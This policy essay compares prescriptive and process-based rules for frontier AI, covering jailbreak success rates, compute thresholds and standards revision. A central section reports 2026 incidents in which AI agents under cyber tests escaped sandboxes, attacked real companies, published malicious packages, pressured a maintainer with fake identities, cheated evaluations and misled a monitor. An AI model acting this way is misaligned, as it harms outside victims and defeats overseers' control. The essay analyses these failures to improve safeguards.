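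The draft gives verifiers a difficult test. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. For example, a model will probably save 1,000 lives through medical research but might help someone cause a million deaths. A verifier who puts the chance of those deaths at 1 in 10,000 expects 100 deaths and approves the model. Another who puts it at 1 in 500 expects 2,000 and rejects it. Neither could show that the other was wrong, and a developer would prefer to hire the one who approves the model.

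### The case for fixed levels

Minimum safeguards set by government would apply to every developer, so none would gain by dropping a costly one. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its commitment to stop unilaterally.

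Support for binding rules is fairly broad, but supporters disagree about how specific the rules should be. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards set by government. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the Trump administration to adopt mandatory standards and independent testing (Johnson, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. Other senators have discussed a general "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Under such a duty, what counts as reasonable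 would be argued case by case.

Hazard levels would make part of an inspector's job much easier, because once a model has a level, the inspector only has to check whether the safeguards for that level are in place. Assigning the level and choosing safeguards strong enough for it is the hard part.

### Can anyone measure the danger?

The danger of an AI model and the strength of its safeguards are much harder to measure than the safeguards of a high-containment laboratory, where an inspector can check whether air flows inward and whether the filters catch fine particles. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts biological AI into risk tiers but describes the tiers as an aid to coordination, not a validated scoring system.

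Developers' own scales don't match either. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the next threshold, helping experts create new ones. Google DeepMind put Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level for weapons but above an earlier alert threshold, and took precautions anyway. To place both models on a single scale, an official would first have to decide whether an alert at Google DeepMind is equivalent to a crossed threshold at Anthropic.

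Researchers have made more progress on measuring safeguards against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sets a minimum standard for resisting a list of readily available jailbreaks, and several frontier models don't meet it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a Frontier Model Forum proposal to grade jailbreaks by how much dangerous ability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. A regulator could base an outcome requirement on tests like these.

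A regulator that lists required safeguards would still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable. In November 2026, test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, put the chance that a single attempt would break a model's chemical-weapons safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and the developer never blocked them, an attacker who tried 50 times would succeed at least once about half the time against the first model and 95% of the time against the second. Whether 1.4% is good enough depends on how quickly the developer notices and bans an attacker, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, treats monitoring and access control as separate safeguards, each with its own limitations.

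The November outline responds to such doubts by arguing that the United States has managed other dangerous technologies and shouldn't wait for a disaster before acting. This is a fair defense of a rough scale when errors would do little harm. If a model is rated one level too high and the developer has to encrypt its weights or monitor its users more closely, the public loses almost nothing. But a rough scale is a poor basis for deciding whether a company may release a model, since rating it too high could withhold a useful medical tool and rating it too low could help someone make a weapon.

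When there is a dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI would put the burden of proof on the developer, and development or deployment would stop until the dispute is resolved. That protects the public while the measurements are poor, but a dispute that no test can settle could hold up a safe model for months. The regulator would then be under heavy pressure to declare the safeguard adequate without knowing whether it is.

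## The 2026 incidents in which AI models under test reached real systems

Developers and governments test how well AI models can attack computer systems to learn which safeguards a model needs before its release. In 2026, models in several of these tests attacked the systems of real companies and people. Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each published a long account of what had failed. Readers can use these accounts to examine whether a specific rule would have prevented each incident, and why the existing safety processes did not.

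In these tests, a model typically has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model works inside a sandbox, a computing environment that limits its effect on outside systems. Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in the public version to measure everything the model can do.

### What happened

Four of the incidents involved Anthropic's Claude models in tests built by an outside partner, the security company Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of them, the earliest from April. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed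 it within about an hour. An unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped. In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed the fourth, a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

In all four, the instructions told the model it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about.

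The problem at OpenAI began during training, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May an agent (a model that works through a long task on its own) left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplies software packages. On 26 May an agent used the same service to reach the internet. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. The security team rebuilt it and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests, but by 8 July agents were online again. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while looking for answers to their test. An OpenAI security alert led to their discovery on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later.

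Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day before that disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

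AISI's incident lasted from 25 to 28 July. The *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose.

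### The safety processes already in place

All three organisations had a safety process. Anthropic had a published safety framework and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company also monitored some high-risk tests live and reviewed a sample of other transcripts afterwards. But by its own account, the security work missed tests, especially those in outside partners' environments. An ISO certificate has the same problem of scope. Lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation, because the head of Irregular co-wrote RAND's study of how to secure model weights.

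OpenAI had tested its sandbox and had a plan for responding to safety incidents. It also used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant this was. They treated it as a security problem in one service, although agents had been getting around their isolation for weeks. Almost eight weeks passed between the first internet access and the alert that exposed it.

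AISI had already worked on this danger. In August 2025 it published a sandboxing toolkit, and in March 2026 it published a benchmark for measuring whether agents can escape from sandboxes. On 7 July it described using AI models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. But AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as they improved.

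A good process would have covered partners' tests, passed on the May warning and reconsidered internet access for each new model. Supporters of process-based standards could cite this to defend them, but the argument would be circular, like the payment-card council's claim that no compliant firm is ever breached.

The processes limited some of the damage. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm, and staff stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, and the review uncovered Anthropic's first three incidents. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed the incidents.

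### Would a ban on internet connections have prevented them?

Suppose a regulator had required test environments to have no internet connection and testers to verify this before each run. With so many runs, the check would have to be automatic, but software can try to reach an outside address in seconds and record the result for an inspector.

| Incident | Was internet access intended? | Would the rule have prevented it? |
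|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | No | Probably, if the check covered every machine |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Only for a supporting service | Only if the rule also banned indirect connections |
| AISI | Yes | Only by forbidding the test as designed |

The ban alone would have added nothing in Anthropic's case, since both companies already believed the environments were offline. Verifying this would have helped. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The check would have to include every machine the model can use during the exercise, since an open connection on any of them is enough for it to reach real systems. Even a company looking for such connections can miss some. Anthropic's July review overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which is why the January incident came to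 light later, although searching old transcripts is harder than testing a live connection.

OpenAI's agents would probably have passed the check. Their sandboxes had no open route to the internet, only a link to the package service, which was itself online. The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws that OpenAI didn't know about, so an ordinary connection test would have found nothing wrong. A stricter rule could ban links to any service that is online. OpenAI would then have had to load the packages in advance, which is inconvenient but seems feasible.

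Even the stricter rule would have left gaps. It applies to tests, but the agents had learned to communicate and reach the internet during training. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and isolation from the internet doesn't necessarily protect a developer's internal systems.

In AISI's case, the rule would have worked only by banning the experiment. AISI wanted to know what a model could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, including internet access, and a sealed test might have understated the danger. A realistic rule would therefore exempt tests that need internet access, and AISI would presumably have used the exemption.

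A narrower rule might have kept most of the test's value. AISI says the agents needed the internet to download tools, and it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It could have allowed connections only to listed sites. GitHub would be an obvious site to list, but the worst behaviour took place there, so the controls would also have needed to let agents download but not post.

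The rule would probably have prevented four of these six incidents, but that does not show how often it would work in general. All four happened in one partner's environments, where internet access had been left open by mistake, so they are closer to one failure than to four. The list also leaves out all the tests that ran safely, with or without a connection. And it is easy to choose a rule that fits known failures.

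The frequency of the behaviour is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 0.004%. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate in AISI's exercise is about 5,000 times the rate in the review, mainly because the exercise was a single difficult test with open internet access, while the review covered a huge variety of tests.

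### Monitoring and impossible tasks

Live monitoring might have helped in more of the incidents than a ban on connections, because it doesn't depend on how the model got online. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. AISI says monitoring designed for its evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents.

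These estimates also rely on hindsight, since the companies now know what to look for. The quality of the monitor matters a great deal too. When Anthropic ran a different monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, it missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated had misled the monitor. A developer could comply with a rule that only required monitoring every run while using a monitor that missed the most worrying case.

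Another possible rule would require testers to confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face incident. AISI had misconfigured some of its instructions, which led agents to wrongly conclude that they could not succeed without going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Requiring a known solution would also make it harder to find out whether a new model can do something that no earlier model could.

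None of these rules would change how a model behaves when a safeguard fails. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than model failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also shown bias in reasoning about whether their targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Isolation is still useful because it limits the damage such a model can do during a test. But many customers will want to connect the released model to the internet, so the developer also needs a process for finding and correcting this behaviour.

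An outcome requirement would cover all six incidents. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and the White House accord contains a similar promise about unintended access to computer systems. But an inspector would have little to check until a model had already escaped the test environment.

### What changed afterwards

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and made three commitments. The first two, tighter controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an action during a run, are specific controls. The third, to reassess how it designs evaluations, is a process, and so is AISI's new requirement that staff justify internet access each time instead of getting it by default. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made all three changes,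 with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluations.

Anthropic adopted almost exactly the rule considered above. It asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to using sandboxes without internet access and to verifying the configuration before every evaluation. Evaluators must also monitor runs live and tell the model which systems it may touch. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator will decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. The rule therefore sets a specific control as the default and a process for exceptions, much like the customized approach in PCI DSS. Anthropic can enforce these practices without a law because it decides who gets early access to its models.

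One of the practices addresses the gap that OpenAI's incident exposed. Before an evaluation, the partner should have the model try to break out of its sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This could reveal flaws that a connection test would miss, but only those the model finds during that attempt.

OpenAI's changes also mix prescriptive controls with process. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is building stronger isolation, so that breaking into one service doesn't by itself open a route to the internet. On the process side, it is setting clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. As part of that process, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30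 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false. An outsider with access to the logs could check whether they did.

The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November, for organisations that test AI models' cyber abilities. It recommends specific controls, such as limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. It also recommends processes, including working out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools, rehearsing emergency shutdowns, and learning from incidents. The guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which is sensible given that Anthropic had wrongly told its models in their instructions that they were offline.

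The incidents also led OpenAI to pause some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) was still on hold. The company said it would first test its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behave as intended. This resembles the safety case that a British offshore operator has to make, except that OpenAI judges the evidence itself instead of submitting it to a regulator. Anthropic called for an industry-wide way of pacing development that outsiders could verify, but its August statement did not specify what evidence a developer should have to produce before continuing.

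AISI may help fill that gap. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge during development, before a model is ready for release. AISI plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

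## How fast specific AI rules go out of date

Formal standards of the kind AISI hopes to inform usually take years to write, and developers may be building very different systems by the time one is finished. A specific rule's value therefore depends on how soon it stops working and how quickly officials can change it.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Most frontier AI laws apply only to models whose training compute, the number of calculations used to train them, exceeds a set threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶, which no model had yet reached. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains the appeal of this measure. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and outsiders can verify the amount fairly easily. A developer can also estimate it before training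 starts and so know in advance whether the law will apply, whereas officials can't measure a model's abilities until the model exists.

But training compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk, and both links can weaken. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that better algorithms were gradually reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If efficiency doubled every year, for example, a capability that took 10²⁶ calculations in 2023 would take an eighth of that in 2026. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one and acquires much of its capability at a fraction of the cost.

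Newer models also do more of their work after training, by reasoning at length before they answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ training calculations but might take only 10²⁴ if the model works longer on each problem. Neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's accounted for this. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training computing and computing per answer. With equal weights, a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations that used ten times as much computing per answer would score the same as one trained with 10²⁶. However, a developer may not know before training how much computing its customers will use.

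The threshold is also becoming too broad. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶, in February 2025. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have passed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the frontier by then. A fixed threshold can therefore cover models that pose little danger and miss smaller, more dangerous ones.

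California's legislators tried to fix each of these problems in turn in SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. To include efficient models, the May version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ calculations in 2024. The final version dropped this and exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. If computing prices halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $25 million in 2028, and the bill would no longer cover an equally capable model.

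President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, but the laws of California, New York and Illinois still use its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as does the draft federal bill from Obernolte and Trahan. California's definition counts the compute used in later rounds of training as well as the first. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and lets a developer argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

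For now the threshold probably still covers the companies it was meant for, since the leading developers presumably all train models well above it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls such thresholds one of the best available ways to pick out models for further scrutiny. Errors in this limited use matter less when crossing the threshold only requires a developer to test its model and publish the results. A rule that used the same threshold to decide which safeguards a model needs would go wrong much sooner.

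The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead of the models themselves, as American law does with banks and insurers. California's $500 million revenue test is a step in this direction. A company's size will probably stay useful as a guide for longer than any measure of its models, although a size test would miss a small firm that distilled a dangerous model.

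### Tests that models have outgrown

A rule could instead apply to models that reach a certain score on a test of dangerous abilities. That would work only while the test could separate dangerous models from safe ones, and such tests have not stayed useful for long.

In August 2024, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The best model they tested solved 17.5% of them without help. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all the tasks the company used, given up to 30 attempts at each. The extra attempts raised the newer model's score, but the test had clearly lost most of its value in about 18 months. If a 2024 law had required stricter safeguards for any model that solved half of Cybench, the leading models would all have met that threshold by 2026. Officials could not have used the score to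 tell which of them could break into a well-defended company.

Models outscored experts on another test before anyone could write it into a rule. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, asks about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. The test could still rank models, but it was too late to use it as an early warning that a model was about to match an expert.

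High scores are also becoming harder to interpret, as AISI found when models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the cost of computing are putting pressure on the researchers who test frontier models, just as the models' abilities become harder to measure. A regulator that relied on a named test would need a replacement ready long before models mastered the current one.

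### How long revisions take

The organisations that maintain security and management standards work much more slowly than this.

| Document | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Version 3.0 in November 2013, version 4.0 in March 2022 | Over 8 years, with smaller updates in between |
| CIS Controls | Version 7 in March 2018, version 8 in May 2021, version 8.1 in June 2024 | About 3 years each |
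| ISO/IEC 27001 | Editions in 2005, 2013 and 2022 | 8 and 9 years |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025 | Lead drafters suggested a review about every 2 years |
| First standard for the EU's AI Act | Requested in May 2023, published in July 2026 | Over 3 years |
| First major amendment of the AI Act | Proposed in November 2025, in force in July 2026 | 8 months |

Firms need time to adapt after a standard is revised. The previous version of PCI DSS, the payment-card security standard, stayed valid for two years after version 4.0 appeared, and firms certified under ISO/IEC 27001 had three years to move to the 2022 edition. Smaller updates can be much faster. The payment-card council acted against outdated encryption within months, but later had to postpone the compliance deadline.

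The AI Act's standards for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use for hiring or police use in investigations, have fallen well behind schedule. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025.

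In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote. This saves time, but comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version, so a flaw found during the consultation could remain in the published standard.

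A year later, only one of the requested standards was out. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems, which makes it process-based. Slow drafting therefore affects process-based standards as well as rules that name controls. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard's goals and definitions don't match what the Act requires. After a standard is published, the Commission still has to review it and list it in the EU's Official Journal. Only then are companies that follow the standard legally presumed to comply.

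The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. The date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

None of these standards is for frontier models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any that were. If it made the request in December 2026 and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, the first one would appear in early 2030. The code of practice took less than a year to write, which is a strong argument for relying on codes while the technology is changing this fast. But a code has less legal weight, because following it doesn't create the same presumption of compliance.

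### Statutes and agency rules

In the United States, an agency can usually change its own rule more easily than Congress can amend a law. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, responds to them and publishes the final rule, which normally takes effect 30 to 60 days later. According to *Legal Considerations*, this process takes several months to several years, and White House review typically adds several months for rules with large economic effects. An agency can skip steps for good cause. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain AI chips to China.

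An agency needs the power to replace the measure a rule uses, as well as to update its threshold quickly. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed in millions of operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became useless, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years. An AI law could fail in the same way if it let an agency raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not replace training compute with another measure. Congress would need to grant the power to change the measure explicitly, because since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

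California chose the slower way to update which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general make these changes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt them.

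The California Department of Technology must also consider whether a definition is simple, whether outsiders can verify it and whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply. Training compute meets each of these criteria better than any capability test, so the department may well recommend a new compute threshold, although it ought to be looking for a different measure.

The EU gave its regulator more freedom, since the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. The Commission can change its guidance even faster. The Act also places lighter duties on a much wider group of general-purpose models, and Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission raised the compute threshold for that group tenfold between its draft and final guidelines in 2025. However, the guidelines aren't legally binding.

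The EU's recent amendment went from proposal to law in eight months, faster than many American agency rules, even though statutes are usually considered slow. But legislators had a deadline in August 2026, and the main changes gave companies more time, which few companies would oppose. Tighter duties would probably take longer, although the same amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

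### An illustrative model

A simple model helps to compare these speeds. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast AI safeguards lose their value. Suppose a required control loses half its protection every *h* years, and officials replace it with a fully effective one every *T* years. After *t* years, the control gives 2^(−t/h) of its original protection. Averaged over the whole period between revisions, this comes to

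(1 − 2^(−T/h)) / ((T/h) × ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. With a revision every three years and protection that halves every six months, T/h is 6. By the end of the three years only a sixty-fourth of the protection is left, and the average is about 24%.

| Time between revisions | Halves every 5 years | Halves every 18 months | Halves every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 97% | 89% | 72% |
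| 1 year | 93% | 80% | 54% |
| 3 years | 82% | 54% | 24% |

Revising a control every six months instead of every three years triples the protection if the control ages quickly, but adds only 15 percentage points if it ages slowly, which may not be worth the disruption.

Suppose officials write a process-based rule instead. Some firms follow it seriously, replacing their controls as soon as they weaken, and keep full protection. The others only produce the documents and get no protection. If the firms face similar risks, average protection equals the share of serious firms, so the percentages in the table are also the break-even points. With revisions every three years, the process-based rule outperforms the slow-ageing control if more than 82% of firms are serious, and the fast-ageing control if more than 24% are. If officials could revise the fast-ageing control every six months, that second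 threshold would rise to 72%.

If half the firms followed a process-based standard in earnest, requiring a specific control and revising it every three years would still be the better choice as long as the control's protection took more than about 16 months to halve.

The model favors named controls by assuming that every firm installs them, an assumption the payment-card figures contradict. If only 80% of firms installed them, the break-even points for revision every three years would fall from 82% to 65% and from 24% to 19%.

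The calculation also assumes that each new version is fully up to date when it takes effect. If drafting and the transition period take a year, a control whose effectiveness halves every six months has already lost three-quarters of it by the time firms must use the control. Average protection with six-monthly revisions then falls from 72% to 18%. For controls that go out of date this quickly, shortening the delay can matter as much as revising more often.

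Averages can make a process-based rule look safer than it is when there are only a few firms, because a thief who wants any frontier model can look for the most careless developer. If each of six developers independently has an 82% chance of taking the process seriously, the chance that all six do is about 30%. A prescribed control protects even the most careless developer as long as it still works, though it is weak everywhere once it is outdated.

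### Lasting controls and ageing processes

Many specific controls last for years, including the five in Cyber Essentials and the payment-card industry's ban on keeping card verification codes. A limit on how many people at an AI developer can copy the model weights should also last, because it doesn't depend on what the newest model can do. A duty to encrypt stored weights can outlast any particular encryption method if the rule refers to a list of approved methods that officials can update.

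The numbers in a control tend to go out of date faster than the control itself. In the earlier example, a limit on how fast data can leave delayed the theft of a model by 23 days. If developers learned to fit the same abilities into a model a tenth the size, the delay would fall to just over two days. The control would still be sound, but officials would have to lower the limit.

Processes can go out of date too. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most existing standards for managing AI risk, including ISO/IEC 42001, were written with narrower systems in mind. An early step under such standards is to define what the system is for and who will use it. The maker of a tool that sorts job applications can do this quickly. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every use, and what the model can do depends partly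 on the instructions and tools that customers give it. Ziosi and colleagues also find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically. A developer could therefore follow every step carefully and still miss the most dangerous use.

A duty to test for dangerous abilities has the same weakness, since it remains in force after the tests stop being useful. Anthropic gave unclear test results as one reason for rewriting its safety framework in February 2026. To include this weakness in the model, suppose the firms that take the process-based rule seriously use tests that lose half their value every 18 months and replace them once a year. Their protection then averages 80% instead of 100%. With the prescribed controls revised every three years, the share of firms that must take the process-based rule seriously for it to match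 the fast-ageing control rises from 24% to 30%. The slow-ageing control averages 82%, so the process-based rule would fall slightly short of it even if every firm took the rule seriously.

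## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The main cases compare as follows.

| Case | Who chooses the controls | Who checks | Best evidence of reduced harm | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | The card industry's council | The merchant, or a firm it pays | 64% of compliant firms reported no breach, against 38% of the rest | Controls lapse after the assessment |
| Cyber Essentials and the CIS Controls | Government or expert panels | An outside body for Cyber Essentials; no compulsory check for the CIS Controls | Israeli firms that had followed similar guidance handled fewer attacks (42% against 49%) | Attackers find a gap or trick the staff |
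| Certified management systems | The firm | A certification body the firm pays | 20% fewer injuries in an American study, almost no change in a Danish one | Narrow scope, or paperwork without much behind it |
| Toxic-chemical planning laws | The factory | A state-authorised planner | Releases fell more than at other American plants | Factories can ignore their plans |
| Food safety plans (HACCP) | The producer, within some fixed limits | Government inspectors | Fewer illnesses after the juice rule | Early gains fade, as with *Salmonella* on chicken |
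| Offshore safety cases | The operator | A regulator that must accept the case | No good comparison | Authors assume safety and look for support, as with the Nimrod |
| Banks' own risk models | The bank | Supervisors who approve the models | None | Banks underestimate risk to hold less capital |
| Frontier AI rules and pledges | The developer | The EU's AI Office, a state office or an auditor the developer picks | None yet | Developers make vague promises or rewrite them |

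### What recurs

Passing an assessment is a weak sign of safety in nearly every case. Target counted as compliant when thieves stole its customers' card numbers, and Anthropic held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when its models broke into real companies' systems from a partner's test environment. An assessor can catch a lapsed control fairly easily by returning without warning, but a bad risk assessment is harder to catch. The Nimrod's reviewers could have reread its safety case every month without finding the flaw, because finding it required redoing the analysis.

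Both approaches also fail without independent checking. Scanning firms chosen and paid by a merchant certified its shop even though it was full of security holes, and auditors in Gujarat reported truthfully far more often once the factories no longer hired them. Offshore regulators found that checking a process-based standard takes more expertise and many more hours than checking a list.

Standards that last tend to mix the two approaches, whichever they began with. PCI DSS began as a list of controls and now lets firms substitute their own. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar shift in American nuclear regulation. Officials first imposed detailed rules on power plants, then began moving towards principles in the 1990s because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island.

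Process-based standards have moved toward fixed requirements, usually because firms set themselves lenient limits. Bank regulators, for example, eventually limited how far a bank's own model could lower its capital requirement. Coglianese and Crum's *Leashes, not guardrails* cites a fall in foodborne illness after the American juice rule as a success for management-based regulation. But that rule also set how much a treatment must reduce germs, so the combination deserves the credit. Cyber Essentials, a short list of controls that has barely changed since 2014, comes closest to avoiding such a mixture, but one of its five controls is the recurring task of installing updates.

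### Why similar rules get different results

One difference between the cases is how well people understand the hazard. A rule can require a guard on a saw, but nobody can write in advance the remedy for dangers peculiar to one drilling rig. Theft of model weights is more like the saw hazard, while loss of control over a model is more like the rig's dangers and is probably even less well understood.

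Partial protection is less effective against opponents who adapt. A factory that filters nine of its ten chimneys removes most of the smoke, but a company that protects almost all of its accounts may still lose everything, because a thief will look for the unprotected ones. Adaptation also shortens the life of any control aimed at one technique, but this doesn't always make a process-based standard the better choice. The ban on storing card verification codes, for example, is a prescriptive control that works whatever method a thief uses. AI adds an unusual complication, because the system being tested can defeat the test by escaping or cheating, as models did in 2026.

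Similarity between firms matters less in regulating frontier AI than in regulating shops or chemical plants. A uniform rule saves officials a lot of work when it covers thousands of similar firms, but little when there are perhaps a dozen developers. Leaving everything to the firms also has little advantage when there are so few, because officials could get to know each developer and set conditions for it individually, as long as they guard against favouritism.

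The cases also differ in whether anyone can count the harm. Loan defaults showed that the German banks' estimates were too low, but regulators cannot wait for a rare catastrophe to reveal a mistake. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this difficulty is a reason to regulate management, but it also makes poor management hard to notice. Where an inspector can check something useful before the harm occurs, such as who can copy the model weights, a rule should specify what is required.

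### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues would begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and add specific rules as good practice emerges. They still want substantial regulation. Developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a new system, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. The best argument for their approach is that a rule written too early can force every company to adopt a practice that turns out not to work and divert effort from finding one that does.

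The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if some of them are wrong. They wrote in 2024, so each assumption is worth checking against what has happened since.

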